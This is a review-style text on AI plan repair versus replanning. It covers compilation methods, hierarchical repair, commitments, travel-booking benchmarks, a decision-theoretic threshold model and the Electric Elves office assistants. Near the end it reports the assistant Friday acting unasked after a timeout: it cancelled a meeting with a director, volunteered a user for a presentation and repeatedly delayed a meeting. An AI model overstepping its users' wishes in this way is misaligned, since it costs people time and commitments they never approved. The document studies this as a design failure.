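*Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (Saetti and Scala, 2022) presented the first method that guarantees the smallest change to the old plan. The method translates the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem in which a plan's cost equals its distance from the old one. Any existing planner that finds a lowest-cost plan therefore also finds the smallest change.

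The translation works as follows:

1. Each action in the old plan becomes free, but only for as many uses as it had in that plan. Using it ticks off the corresponding step.
2. Every other action costs 1, including extra repetitions of old actions.
3. Once the planner has reached the goal, it performs a "switch" action, which is free and prevents any further real actions.
4. For each old step that it hasn't ticked off, the planner must then perform a dummy "give up" action that costs 1.

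In the grid example, the detour adds four new moves and drops three old ones, a total of 4 + 3 = 7 changes. The fresh route makes 5 + 6 = 11 changes, so the planner chooses the detour.

Saetti and Scala proved that the translation always preserves the solution with the smallest distance and adds facts and actions only in proportion to the length of the old plan. But the new costs replace the original ones, so a planner using this translation will follow a long, high-cost stretch of the old plan to avoid adding one low-cost action.

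To test the method, Saetti and Scala took problems from seven domains of the 2018 International Planning Competition and used the shortest competition plan for each as the old plan. They disturbed each starting state by carrying out one, two or five random actions, then gave the planners 30 minutes per problem. Their 2025 article reports a total of 694 problems, but its results by size of disturbance cover 666, the number in the 2022 version.

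Two of the four planners, A\* and Delfi1, guarantee a plan with the lowest cost, while Lama and BFWS look for a good plan without this guarantee. The table shows how many problems each planner solved by repair and by replanning from scratch. Each column covers 106 problems for A\* and Delfi1 and 116 for Lama and BFWS.

| Planner | One random action: repair / replanning | Two: repair / replanning | Five: repair / replanning |
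|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | 75 / 60 | 65 / 62 | 53 / 59 |
| Delfi1 | 83 / 82 | 75 / 82 | 71 / 79 |
| Lama | 86 / 84 | 84 / 83 | 80 / 80 |
| BFWS | 61 / 56 | 65 / 56 | 60 / 61 |

Saetti and Scala conclude that repair is better for small disturbances and replanning is better after five random actions. They suggest that a repair method is biased towards reusing actions that have become irrelevant, while a planner that starts from scratch is not.

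The table supports this only partly. After five random actions, replanning does clearly better than repair for A\* and Delfi1, but there is almost no difference for Lama and BFWS. Delfi1 already did better by replanning after two. When replanning overtakes repair also seems to depend on technical details. In the 2022 version of the experiment, A\* solved 49 problems by repair and 37 by replanning, even after five random actions. In that version, Delfi1 usually searched less when repairing, but it lost a lot of time preparing the translated problems, which come in a form it handles badly.

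The results for stability are much clearer. In Termes, a block-building domain, Delfi1's repaired plans were an average distance of 0.67 from the old plans, compared with 28.9 for its fresh plans. In Spider, a card game, the averages were 10.4 and 37.5. In Caldera, a computer security domain, the old actions were always still sufficient and the repaired plans were at distance 0. Replanning still gave an average distance of about 4, perhaps because the random actions had made some of the old steps unnecessary.

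The guarantee holds only if the planner finds the plan with the lowest cost. When Lama used the translation in Termes, where the old plans were very long, its repaired plans were at an average distance of 1,028 from the old ones, further than its fresh plans, which averaged 683.

The older LPG-adapt performed well in some domains. In Termes, it solved 54 problems to Delfi1's 37, and its average distance was only slightly larger, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. In Agricola, it solved 16 problems to Delfi1's 13, but its average distance was 110 compared with Delfi1's 18. LPG-adapt couldn't attempt four of the seven domains because it doesn't support actions whose effects depend on the circumstances.

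Sometimes people have already checked several plans for the same task, and a new plan only needs to resemble one of them. Saetti and Scala extended the translation so that the planner can choose which old plan to adapt. This tends to reduce the distance between the old and new plans, but it makes the search harder. The planner Delfi1 solved 222 problems with one old plan, 196 with two and 181 with five.

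### What the worst case means

These results are compatible with Nebel and Koehler's proof that reusing a plan offers no guaranteed gain in efficiency, because the proof concerns the hardest problems a planner could face. Both planning and plan reuse are *PSPACE-complete*, meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponentially long in some cases.

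An old plan may not help, even after a small change. In a variation on the earlier courier example, the plan for a hard delivery problem is simply to hire a courier, who then falls ill. Only one fact has changed, but the old plan contains nothing useful, so the planner has to solve the hard problem. A repair method that was fast after every one-fact change could therefore solve every planning problem quickly.

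Nebel and Koehler showed that keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be strictly harder than planning from scratch. A planner that needs any working plan can stop when it finds one, but finding the plan closest to the old one also requires showing that no closer plan works.

The experiments don't contradict either result, because they used disturbances that usually left much of the old plan usable. If a closed door affects one action out of thirty, the other twenty-nine are still useful for working out how to reach the goal. The proof shows that reusing a plan can't be guaranteed to reduce planning effort on every problem, but it doesn't show how often it does. Estimating that requires experiments on realistic disturbances, and a few random actions are only a rough substitute for the failures that occur in a warehouse or on a spacecraft.

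### Repairing hierarchical plans

Many practical planners start with a large task instead of searching through individual actions. They use *methods*, or recipes, to divide the task into smaller ones until only actions remain. This is called *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning. For example, one method may divide observing a star into preparing the instrument and taking the picture, and another may divide the preparation into pointing and calibrating.

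The resulting tree of tasks helps with repair because it shows which part of the plan an action belongs to. If calibration fails, the planner can replace the preparation and keep the rest of the plan. If that doesn't work, it can move up the tree and replace the whole observation.

Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, examined three repair methods:

- SHOPFIXER records causal links between the actions and tasks. After a disturbance, it uses them to find which part of the tree will fail, and jumps straight back to the decision that it needs to change.
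- IPyHOPPER keeps no such record. It repairs the smallest part of the tree that contains the failure, simulates the rest of the plan, and repairs the next failure if there is one. When a repair doesn't work, it goes back through its decisions one at a time.
- REWRITE creates a new planning problem whose solution has to begin with the actions already carried out. It doesn't try to keep the rest of the plan similar.

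The comparison showed that these algorithms define a valid repair differently. Suppose a method divides a task into actions a, b and c, and c becomes impossible after the robot has carried out a and b. Another method divides the same task into a′, b′ and c′. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER treat the task as failed and restart it using the second method, so the robot carries out a, b, a′, b′, c′ in total. REWRITE rejects this sequence because no single method produces it.

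This made a practical difference in a satellite domain, where in one case an instrument lost its calibration just before taking a picture. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER made the obvious repair, which was to calibrate it again. But the domain's methods always put an observation between two calibrations, so REWRITE reported that no repair existed. However, REWRITE can find some repairs that the other two can't, because it can treat the completed actions as the beginning of a different method.

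Zaidins and colleagues ran each of 70 problems 50 times, with one random disturbance per run and a 300-second limit. In the satellite domain, SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER solved everything, while REWRITE solved between 60% and 85%. In the planetary rover domain, SHOPFIXER failed in 35 of 1,000 runs, IPyHOPPER in 97 and REWRITE in 99. IPyHOPPER ran out of time in 78 of its failures, whereas when REWRITE failed, it had nearly always proved that no plan met its definition of a repair.

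The third domain, Openstacks, involves manufacturing products to fill orders. SHOPFIXER and REWRITE solved all the problems, and IPyHOPPER ran out of time in about 3% of runs. REWRITE did better than in the earlier domains partly because the researchers had added an action that resets an order, so that a disturbance couldn't make the problem unsolvable. A designer can therefore make plans easier to repair by including actions that undo earlier ones, even if a plan that goes well would never use them.

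IPyHOPPER was generally fastest on small problems, where SHOPFIXER's record-keeping took more time than it saved. SHOPFIXER did better on large ones. REWRITE was usually the slowest, but Zaidins and colleagues warn against giving this result much weight. They had to program REWRITE themselves because no working version was available, and its inventors hadn't yet tried to make it efficient. Their team also included the developers of IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER. The experiments measured success and speed but not plan distance, so they don't show which method changes the plan least.

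### Changed actions and broken commitments

The main objection to plan stability is that it counts changes to the plan rather than broken commitments. William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued in 2005 that replanning should respect the commitments a plan has created. A new plan can change ten actions that nobody relies on without breaking a commitment, but it might break one by dropping a single promised delivery.

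Talamadupula and colleagues give the example of a rover that has agreed to send another rover's results to Earth. Suppose the first rover's own goals are to photograph a rock and reach a shelter, and it has promised to relay the results from a ridge along the way. Before leaving its base, it learns that the slope between the rock and the ridge is too steep to drive up, though it can still drive down. The rover could skip the ridge or visit it first.

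| Plan | Actions | Distance | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan | Base to rock, photograph rock, rock to ridge, relay results, ridge to shelter | – | – |
| Skip the ridge | Base to rock, photograph rock, rock to shelter | 4 | Broken |
| Visit the ridge first | Base to ridge, relay results, ridge to rock, photograph rock, rock to shelter | 6 | Kept |

Skipping the ridge gives the smaller plan distance because it drops three actions and adds one. Visiting the ridge first replaces all three drives, but it keeps the promise to relay the other rover's results to Earth. A plan with the same actions as the original would have distance 0, yet the rover could still break the promise by relaying the results after a deadline.

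Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, tested whether keeping a new plan similar to the original also protects commitments in practice. They used an invented warehouse where forklifts and transport vehicles bring packages to packers. Packages could fall off, and vehicles could break down and have to be towed to a garage by a tow truck. The 48 problems involved between 1 and 12 packages.

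The same planner solved each problem in three ways: ignoring the old plan, trying to drop as few of its actions as possible, and trying to break as few commitments as possible. A commitment was a fact from the old plan that involved one of the vehicles or packers, such as a certain forklift holding a certain package.

The planner that tried to keep old actions produced the most similar plans, but it generally broke the most commitments, even more than replanning from scratch. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest that the few actions that changed may have been the ones that created commitments, and that some unchanged actions may no longer have fulfilled commitments because the state of the warehouse was different.

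Replanning from scratch was also faster by orders of magnitude, the opposite of what Fox and colleagues found. LPG-adapt begins its search with the old plan, whereas the warehouse planner began from nothing and had to satisfy additional goals to preserve old actions. Keeping a plan similar can therefore speed up planning or slow it down, depending on whether the planner starts from the old plan or is only required to stay close to it.

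The warehouse experiment is good evidence that plan similarity is an unreliable substitute for keeping commitments. But it probably doesn't show how much harm the broken commitments would do, because the researchers derived all the commitments automatically from the old plan and gave them equal weight. For example, a packer may not care that a different forklift delivered a package if it arrived just as punctually.

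There is also a case for counting changed actions, because some reasons for valuing stability have nothing to do with promises. A supervisor has to understand and approve every change, including those that affect nobody else. Talamadupula and colleagues accept this and list three benefits of keeping the new plan similar to the old one: fewer changes to communicate, fewer to explain, and less extra simulation when the planner's model of the world is incomplete.

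A planner can also compute plan distance without knowing other agents' plans, but it needs a list of commitments in order to protect them. Babli and colleagues note that, in Talamadupula and colleagues' approach, an agent has to publish its plan in advance and the others have to reply with the parts they rely on. That may be impractical if communication is limited or the others want to keep their plans private.

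As a compromise, Babli and colleagues propose counting changes in the resources that a plan uses. Suppose two robots share a building with two lifts, and one has booked the left-hand lift. If its route changes, it could keep using that lift or switch to the other, which the second robot expects to use. Both new plans may change the same number of actions, but keeping the original lift is less likely to get in the second robot's way. In tests on groups of agents, repairs that reused the original resources caused fewer failures for other agents than replanning or ordinary stable repair did. When failures were unavoidable, the other agents lost less time.

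If the commitments are known, a planner can account for both concerns by penalizing some changes more than others. Saetti and Scala's translation gives each dropped action a penalty of 1, but the penalty could be higher for an action that someone relies on. If dropping "relay results" had a penalty of 5, the total for skipping the ridge would be 8, while the total for visiting it first would still be 6. Somebody has to set these penalties, which is easier for a travel booking with a fixed cancellation fee than for a promise to a colleague.

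## Travel bookings: when to repair, replan or give up

If an airline cancels a flight, an agent that books an entirely new trip may solve the problem but throw away hotel rooms, tickets and plans with friends that were still fine. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often three kinds of revision succeed and how much of the old trip each one keeps.

Yuan and colleagues adapted their trips from a benchmark that Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *TREK*. The benchmark uses an invented database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars, so a program can check exactly whether an itinerary works. The bookings must exist, fit the budget, leave enough travel time and meet needs that the traveller hasn't spelled out, such as facilities for children. Language-model agents often failed to plan such trips from scratch, even with search tools.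 The best of 15, GPT-5.6, produced a fully valid itinerary for 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. Yuan and colleagues set an easier task, because their methods started with a valid itinerary that the traveller had already accepted.

### Three ways to revise a trip

In 500 of the test cases, one booking became unavailable. In 375 of these, the trip could still go ahead with a different flight, hotel or attraction. In the other 125, the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so the right response was to report that the request was impossible. Another 200 cases, all solvable, involved two or three lost bookings at once. Each method received the original request, the accepted itinerary, the list of lost bookings and the updated database.

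- *Replanning* used a language model to extract the requirements from the request. Z3, a constraint solver, then searched for a combination of bookings that met them all. It ignored the old itinerary.
- *Hierarchical repair* used IPyHOPPER, which rebuilt the tree of tasks behind the itinerary and looked for substitutes for the lost bookings. It didn't use a language model.
- *Local editing* used a language model to add, replace or delete items in the itinerary. Yuan and colleagues adapted it from iTIMO, a project on changing the sights in a tour. The model had one more round of planning than there were lost bookings.

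Swapping one hotel for another counts as one edit here, although it has a plan distance of 2. The share kept is the percentage of original items (such as the flight on a route or the hotel in a city) that stay the same. Both measures cover only successful revisions.

### One lost booking

| Method | Language model | Trips repaired (of 375) | Impossible requests recognised (of 125) | Overall success | Edits | Share kept |
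|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 360 | 125 | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Replanning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 338 | 85 | 84.6% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Replanning | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 332 | 123 | 91.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 359 | 125 | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 314 | 125 | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local editing | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 318 | 125 | 88.6% | 1.0 | 92% |
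| Local editing | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 275 | 60 | 67.0% | 1.0 | 92% |

Hierarchical repair and replanning with Gemini succeeded almost equally often, but replanning made more edits, 6.6 for one lost booking. The difference was just as large on the 346 trips that both methods repaired, so it can't be explained by repair succeeding only on easier trips. Nothing discouraged the extra edits, since the solver had no instruction to prefer the old bookings. Penalizing each edit, as Saetti and Scala do, would probably reduce the number, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

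The two methods mostly failed on different trips. Replanning repaired 14 trips that hierarchical repair couldn't, and hierarchical repair repaired 13 that replanning couldn't. Both methods failed on only two trips. An agent that tried hierarchical repair first, checked the result and replanned only after a failure would have repaired 373 of the 375 trips.

Recognising when to give up made a large difference to the scores. With DeepSeek, replanning repaired more trips than local editing but had lower overall success, because it recognised only 85 of the 125 impossible requests. Failing to find an itinerary earned no credit, since that doesn't prove that none exists. However, all the impossible requests involved a required hotel, so the results provide little evidence about other reasons to give up.

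Local editing made small changes but used more tokens than replanning, about 19,500 to 24,200 per case compared with 900 to 1,400. Hierarchical repair used no tokens and typically took two seconds.

### Several lost bookings

| Method | Language model | Trips repaired (of 200) | Trips repaired after losing a flight, hotel and attraction (of 50) | Edits | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 186 | 46 | 9.1 | 57% |
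| Replanning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 171 | 40 | 9.1 | 57% |
| Replanning | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 168 | 40 | 9.0 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 178 | 41 | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 134 | 19 | 2.1 | 86% |
| Local editing | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 151 | 32 | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 134 | 24 | 2.2 | 86% |

When trips had lost several bookings, replanning with Gemini repaired 93.0% of them and hierarchical repair 89.0%. The whole difference came from the 100 trips that had lost both a flight and an attraction, of which replanning repaired 90 and hierarchical repair 82. Each method repaired 96 of the other 100. One-for-one substitution could be harder when both are lost because a replacement flight may arrive too late for a planned visit, but this is only a guess, since the groups of trips weren't matched for difficulty.

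Replanning's lead is also uncertain. With DeepSeek or Qwen, replanning did worse than hierarchical repair. Even with Gemini, it was ahead by only eight trips, and IPyHOPPER reached its 300-second time limit on twelve. Only replanning succeeded on 19 trips, and only hierarchical repair succeeded on 11. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

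Hierarchical repair averaged 2.23 edits, exactly one per lost booking. In 89% of these cases, then, it was enough to replace each lost booking and leave the rest of the trip unchanged.

### A threshold between repair and replanning

Yuan and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every respect, and offer guidelines for choosing one. Tewari, who works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, uses a mathematical model to derive a rule for making the choice.

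The model describes damage by its depth d, the share of the remaining actions that a disruption puts in doubt. This includes the actions that can't go ahead and everything that depends on them. If a plan has 30 actions left and 6 are in doubt, d is 0.2. The other quantities are:

- V, the value of completing the best plan still available, and n, the number of actions left.
- c_R(d), the cost of the computation and delay involved in a repair, which rises with the damage, and c_P, the corresponding cost of replanning, which doesn't.
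- Δ(d), the quality loss, meaning how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one.
- δ_R(d) and δ_P, the plan distance per remaining action after repair and after replanning.
- σ, the price per changed action, which covers the trouble that each dropped or added action causes for other people.
- W, the value of giving up on the plan, for example by handing the problem to a human.

The three options are then worth:

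repair = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × n × δ_R(d)

replanning = V − c_P − σ × n × δ_P

giving up = W

Repair is better than replanning if

c_R(d) + Δ(d) + σ × n × δ_R(d) < c_P + σ × n × δ_P

The left-hand side is zero when there is no damage and rises with depth, while the right-hand side stays the same, so the two can be equal at only one depth, the threshold. The agent should repair below the threshold and replan above it, unless giving up is worth more than either.

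Tewari's baseline example has n = 30, c_P = 3, c_R(d) = 6d^1.2 and Δ(d) = 8d^1.5. Replanning gives a plan distance of 24, for instance by dropping twelve actions and adding twelve, and repair gives a distance of 7.5d. The table shows the total cost of each option, rounded to one decimal place.

| Option | Computation and delay | Quality loss | Plan distance | Total if changes are free | Total at 0.25 per change |
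|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, depth 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Repair, depth 0.32 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Repair, depth 0.52 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Repair, depth 0.65 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Replanning, any depth | 3.0 | 0 | 24 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

If changes are free, the threshold is about 0.32. If each change costs 0.25, the threshold rises to about 0.65, because replanning changes far more of the plan than repair does. If each change costs more than about 0.67, repair is better than replanning however deep the damage is.

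A high penalty per change can also make giving up the best choice. Suppose completing the plan is worth 40 and handing the problem to a human is worth 30. At 0.25, replanning is worth 40 − 3 − 6 = 31, so the agent never needs to give up. At 0.5, replanning is worth only 25. The agent should then repair damage up to a depth of about 0.64 and hand over anything worse.

How heavily a planner should penalise changes depends on who relies on the plan. *TripTide* (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of disrupted holidays, distinguishes "Flexi-Venturers", who are happy to change their plans, from "Plan-Bound" travellers. When a single activity falls through, a Plan-Bound traveller allows changes only to that activity, which amounts to a very high penalty for changing anything else. If the traveller has to approve the itinerary again after any change, however small, that requirement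 doesn't affect the choice between repair and replanning, because it applies to both.

### How damage spreads

The same initial failure can do very different amounts of damage, depending on how the actions in a plan depend on each other. If one action fails at random, the average number of actions in doubt is

1 + R / n

where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain of actions in between. In a fully serial plan of 30 actions, every action depends on all the earlier ones. That gives R = 30 × 29 / 2 = 435, so one failure puts an average of 15.5 actions in doubt, or 52% of the plan. If the same 30 actions form three independent chains of ten, R is 135 and the average is 5.5 actions, or 18%.

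With free changes and a threshold of 0.32, the agent should therefore replan after an average failure in the serial plan and repair after one in the three-chain plan. In the serial plan, it should still repair if one of the last nine actions fails, since few others depend on it. In the three-chain plan, it should replan only if the first action of a chain fails. At 0.25 per change, repair is better for an average failure in either plan.

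Tewari suggests rewarding planners for plans with fewer dependencies. But the formula gives a worst case, because it assumes every dependent action is affected. If a replacement flight arrives at the same time as the cancelled one, the hotel and the museum visit are unaffected. This usually happened in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

### When to measure the damage

An agent may not know how deep the damage is until it has checked the rest of the plan. This check can be valued in the same way as a road report. Suppose changes are free and the depth is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. Repair costs 0.6 or 7.0, an average of 3.8, so an agent that doesn't check should replan at a cost of 3. An agent that checks can repair the minor damage and replan after the major damage, at an average cost of 1.8. The check is therefore worth up to 1.2.

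If the depth were either 0.5 or 0.8, the agent would replan either way, so the check would be worthless. Measuring the damage is useful only when its depth could fall on either side of the threshold. "Always replan" is therefore a sensible rule where damage is predictably deep, as long as replanning is better than giving up.

### If replanning becomes almost free

Language models are making it easier to produce new plans. If neither replanning nor changing a plan carries a penalty, the threshold in Tewari's model falls to zero, and the agent should make a new plan after every disruption. With a penalty of 0.25 per change, removing the penalty for replanning lowers the threshold only from 0.65 to about 0.48. Tewari concludes that once replanning carries no penalty, the only reason to keep a plan is that other people rely on it. An agent designed without a penalty for changes may therefore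 keep rearranging other people's schedules for very little gain.

This conclusion assumes that a new plan is always available and always the best one. Real planners can fail, which is another reason to keep a plan that mostly works. Tewari extends the model to include this risk. If replanning fails one time in five, giving up after a failure is worth 20, and repair always works, the threshold at 0.25 per change rises from 0.65 to about 0.80. The conclusion also assumes that every repair costs something or lowers quality, because an agent that can fix small faults perfectly and for free has no reason to replan because of them.

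### Repeated repairs

Tewari also models repeated disruptions. Because every revision has a cost, the agent should tolerate small faults that it would never accept in a new plan. Suppose a revision costs 1 and two periods remain. If nothing else can go wrong, the agent should tolerate a fault that costs up to 0.5 per period. If there is a 50% chance of another disruption that would spoil the revised plan, it should tolerate up to 0.67. More frequent disruptions can justify fewer revisions, because each revision is useful for less time.

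Repairs also build up what Tewari calls patch debt. Like a quick fix to a computer program, each one makes the plan a little more awkward to carry out. In one example, every past repair adds 0.09 to the cost of each later period. After five repairs, a sixth would raise this added cost to 0.54 per period. Making a new plan costs at most 3.45 more than the sixth repair but removes the debt, so its total cost is lower after about seven periods. If the cost of the debt keeps growing with each repair, the agent must eventually make a new plan. If it levels off, or if some repairs tidy the plan up, the agent may never need to.

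### How well the model fits

Tewari tested the propositions numerically and found no violations in 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model. This is good evidence that the mathematics is right, but not that real agents face costs of this shape. Tewari fitted no parameters to data and compared the model with Yuan and colleagues' results only qualitatively, by placing four of their comparisons on a chart of the model's predictions. One of these, replanning's lead after several losses, is placed in the region of deep damage and capable replanners, where the model predicts that replanning is better.

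That match is weak support. The lead may be due to chance or the time limit, and it isn't clear that the damage was deep, since successful repairs kept 87% of the itinerary. The token counts also conflict with the assumption that slight damage has a repair cost near zero, because local editing used roughly 17 to 24 times as many tokens as replanning to change a single item. Tewari acknowledges that the cost of repair by a language model may hardly depend on the damage. In the baseline example, a fixed cost above 3 per repair would make replanning better at every depth when changes are free.

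The penalty for each changed action is the hardest quantity to set because it is a policy choice. Developers can use an agent's logs to measure the resources that repair and replanning use, and they can estimate the quality loss by occasionally running both on the same disruption. A single penalty for all changes, like plan distance, doesn't distinguish promises from other actions.

### Plan repair by language models

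Yuan and colleagues told each method which bookings had gone, but an agent at work often has to find out for itself. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine language models on 400 tasks that required software tools, such as a flight search, and made some of the tools fail. Some failures produced an error message, while in silent failures the tool returned a plausible but wrong answer. An agent recovered if it retried a tool that had failed temporarily, found a way round one that had failed permanently, or stopped if there was none. The table shows average recovery rates when the instructions warned that tools might fail.

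| Failure | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Agents tended to trust the wrong answers and build on them. The warning helped some models a great deal. When failures were silent and temporary, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task completion rate from 7% to 43%. Larger models weren't much better at recovering. Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery. Six models from different developers are too few to establish a rule, and newer models may do better.

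Once an agent has found the faulty part of a plan, it has to write a replacement that fits what comes before and after. Most language models write from left to right, which makes it hard to fill a gap. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and can fill them in any order. *PLAN-AND-PATCH* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types using 8-billion-parameter models. Each model was asked to restore missing parts of correct travel and meeting plans. The diffusion model produced a valid plan in 53.7% of cases and the left-to-right model in 27.0%, although the left-to-right model was better at writing whole plans (48.6% against 33.0%).

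The advantage came entirely from trips, where the diffusion model succeeded in 93.3% of cases and the ordinary model in 35.7%. In one example, the gap was in a line about flying from Vienna to Mykonos, and the ordinary model filled it with a copy of the next line. On meetings, both models succeeded in less than 20% of cases. They also did about equally well at repairing household and crafting plans after training on those tasks.

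In the travel and meeting tests, the researchers showed the models where the gap was. On the household and crafting tasks, they also tested having a language model choose which steps to rewrite. When it had a correct plan to compare against, the diffusion model's repairs succeeded in 29.1% of cases and the ordinary model's in 29.7%. Without a correct plan, success fell to 17.1% and 21.1%. The fall came from the household tasks, while success on the crafting tasks rose slightly.

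Other systems use a record of which steps depend on which to decide how much of a plan to rewrite. *Atomic Task Graph* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model break a task into small steps and record how it did so. When a step fails, the system traces the failure to the decision that produced the step, keeps the parts that have passed their checks and repairs the rest. With Llama 3 8B, an older and much smaller model than today's best, it scored 64% on simulated household tasks, compared with 21% for the best alternative. Repair accounts for only part of the gain, because the system also plans differently and tries to detect faults before acting. *GraSP* (2026) limits each repair to a set number of steps near the failure and replans if that isn't enough. This limit is a simple threshold, but it is the same no matter who relies on the plan.

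*LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies local repair to two-armed robots. A model that interprets camera images checks the state of the world, and a conventional planner repairs the plan. If something knocks over a support while the robot is building a toy bridge, the system keeps the remaining steps for the beam and uses regression, as PLANEX did, to work out what must be true before they can resume. The planner then only has to work out how to put the support back. If the combined plan fails a check, the system replaces more of the old steps. When the researchers made the system replan all the remaining actions instead, the average number of unnecessarily repeated actions rose from 0.2 to 1.6.

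## Office assistants: when software should decide and when it should wait

Tewari's model gives a fixed value to handing a problem to a human. In practice the human may take an hour to answer, or never answer, while other people wait for a decision. Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when they set up software assistants that worked day and night for members of a research group.

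*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of the same name that gave each user an assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user through their calendar, computer activity and a GPS receiver. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday could ask them whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without them, or it could make that decision alone. The assistants also ordered lunch and held auctions to choose the speaker for the group's research meetings.

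A meeting is a commitment to everyone who plans to attend. A wrong decision wastes their time, and so does a late one.

### Why a single handover failed

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a first version of Friday that learned from its users. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A learning program used the answers to build two decision trees, which are branching series of questions. One tree chose an action, and the other chose whether to act or ask.

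Once Friday had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer. When none came, colleagues turned up at the meeting room and wasted their time. The researchers therefore added a time limit. After five minutes without an answer, Friday took whatever action the first tree recommended.

This caused several failures. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out. In another case, a Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

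The time limit made Friday decide in exactly the cases where it had learned not to. It also treated a small informal meeting and a meeting with the director alike. The 50 delays had a different cause. Friday applied its rule correctly each time but did not account for the growing nuisance to everyone else. Scerri and colleagues thought the learning program might eventually have found better rules, but only with a very large amount of training data.

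### Planning several handovers

Their remedy was a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as someone makes the decision. Some steps pass the decision to the user, to another person or back to the software. Others allow more time for the decision, for example by postponing the meeting. A strategy might be to ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there is no answer, keep waiting, and finally let Friday decide.

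To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate their expected utility from four things: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon each is likely to respond, how much a delay costs the team, and what each time-buying step costs and gains. For the strategy "ask the user, then decide at time T", the formula is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [q_U − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [q_A − W(T)]

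Here q_U and q_A are the values of the user's and the assistant's decisions, p(t) is the probability density of the user answering at time t, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting until t. The first term covers the cases in which the user answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 4 more than the software's, the user answers at a rate of 0.1 per minute, and a delay of t minutes costs 0.01t². Waiting slightly longer brings a chance of the better decision but adds to the cost of delay. It pays as long as

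rate of answering × (q_U − q_A) > rate at which the cost is rising

or 0.1 × 4 > 0.02t. The two sides are equal at t = 20, so the software should take over after 20 minutes. The table shows how much each policy gains compared with deciding immediately.

| Policy | Chance that the user decides | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 0% | 0 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | 39% | 1.39 |
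| Ask, then decide after 20 minutes | 86% | 2.27 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 100% | 2.00 |

Waiting indefinitely does fairly well here because the user answers after ten minutes on average. Electric Elves users took about five minutes to answer when Friday opened a window on their office computer, but about an hour when it contacted them on a handheld device. At the handheld rate, waiting indefinitely would lose 68, and the software should take over after only 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Asking the user and waiting that long gains just 0.11, so it isn't worthwhile if the harm from interrupting the user is greater than that.

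The best time to take over also depends on how the harm from delay grows. If it rises by a constant 0.1 per minute, the software should never take the decision back. If it rises by 0.5 per minute, the software shouldn't ask at all. A takeover partway through makes sense in this model because each further minute of delay adds more harm than the last.

If the software postpones the meeting by 15 minutes at minute 20, the penalty for waiting rises as slowly as it did at minute 5, and the software can leave the decision with the user until minute 35. Postponing is worth about 1.45, minus the inconvenience to the other participants. Scerri and colleagues found that postponing helps most when the user is moderately likely to answer. A user who answers quickly doesn't need the extra time, and one who hardly ever answers won't use it.

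No single strategy is best for every problem. In randomly generated problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy involved more than one handover about 70% of the time. When the harm from delay grew very slowly, handing the decision to the best decision-maker and waiting was usually enough, but when it grew fast, the best strategy was usually to give that person a brief chance to decide and then take over.

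### The second version

Friday also had to respond when its user moved around, so the researchers turned the model into a *Markov decision process*. This resembles Boutilier's method for road checks, except that the system always knows which state it is in. Each meeting had 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location and any answer. An algorithm worked out the best action for every state beforehand, and Friday looked up the action as events unfolded.

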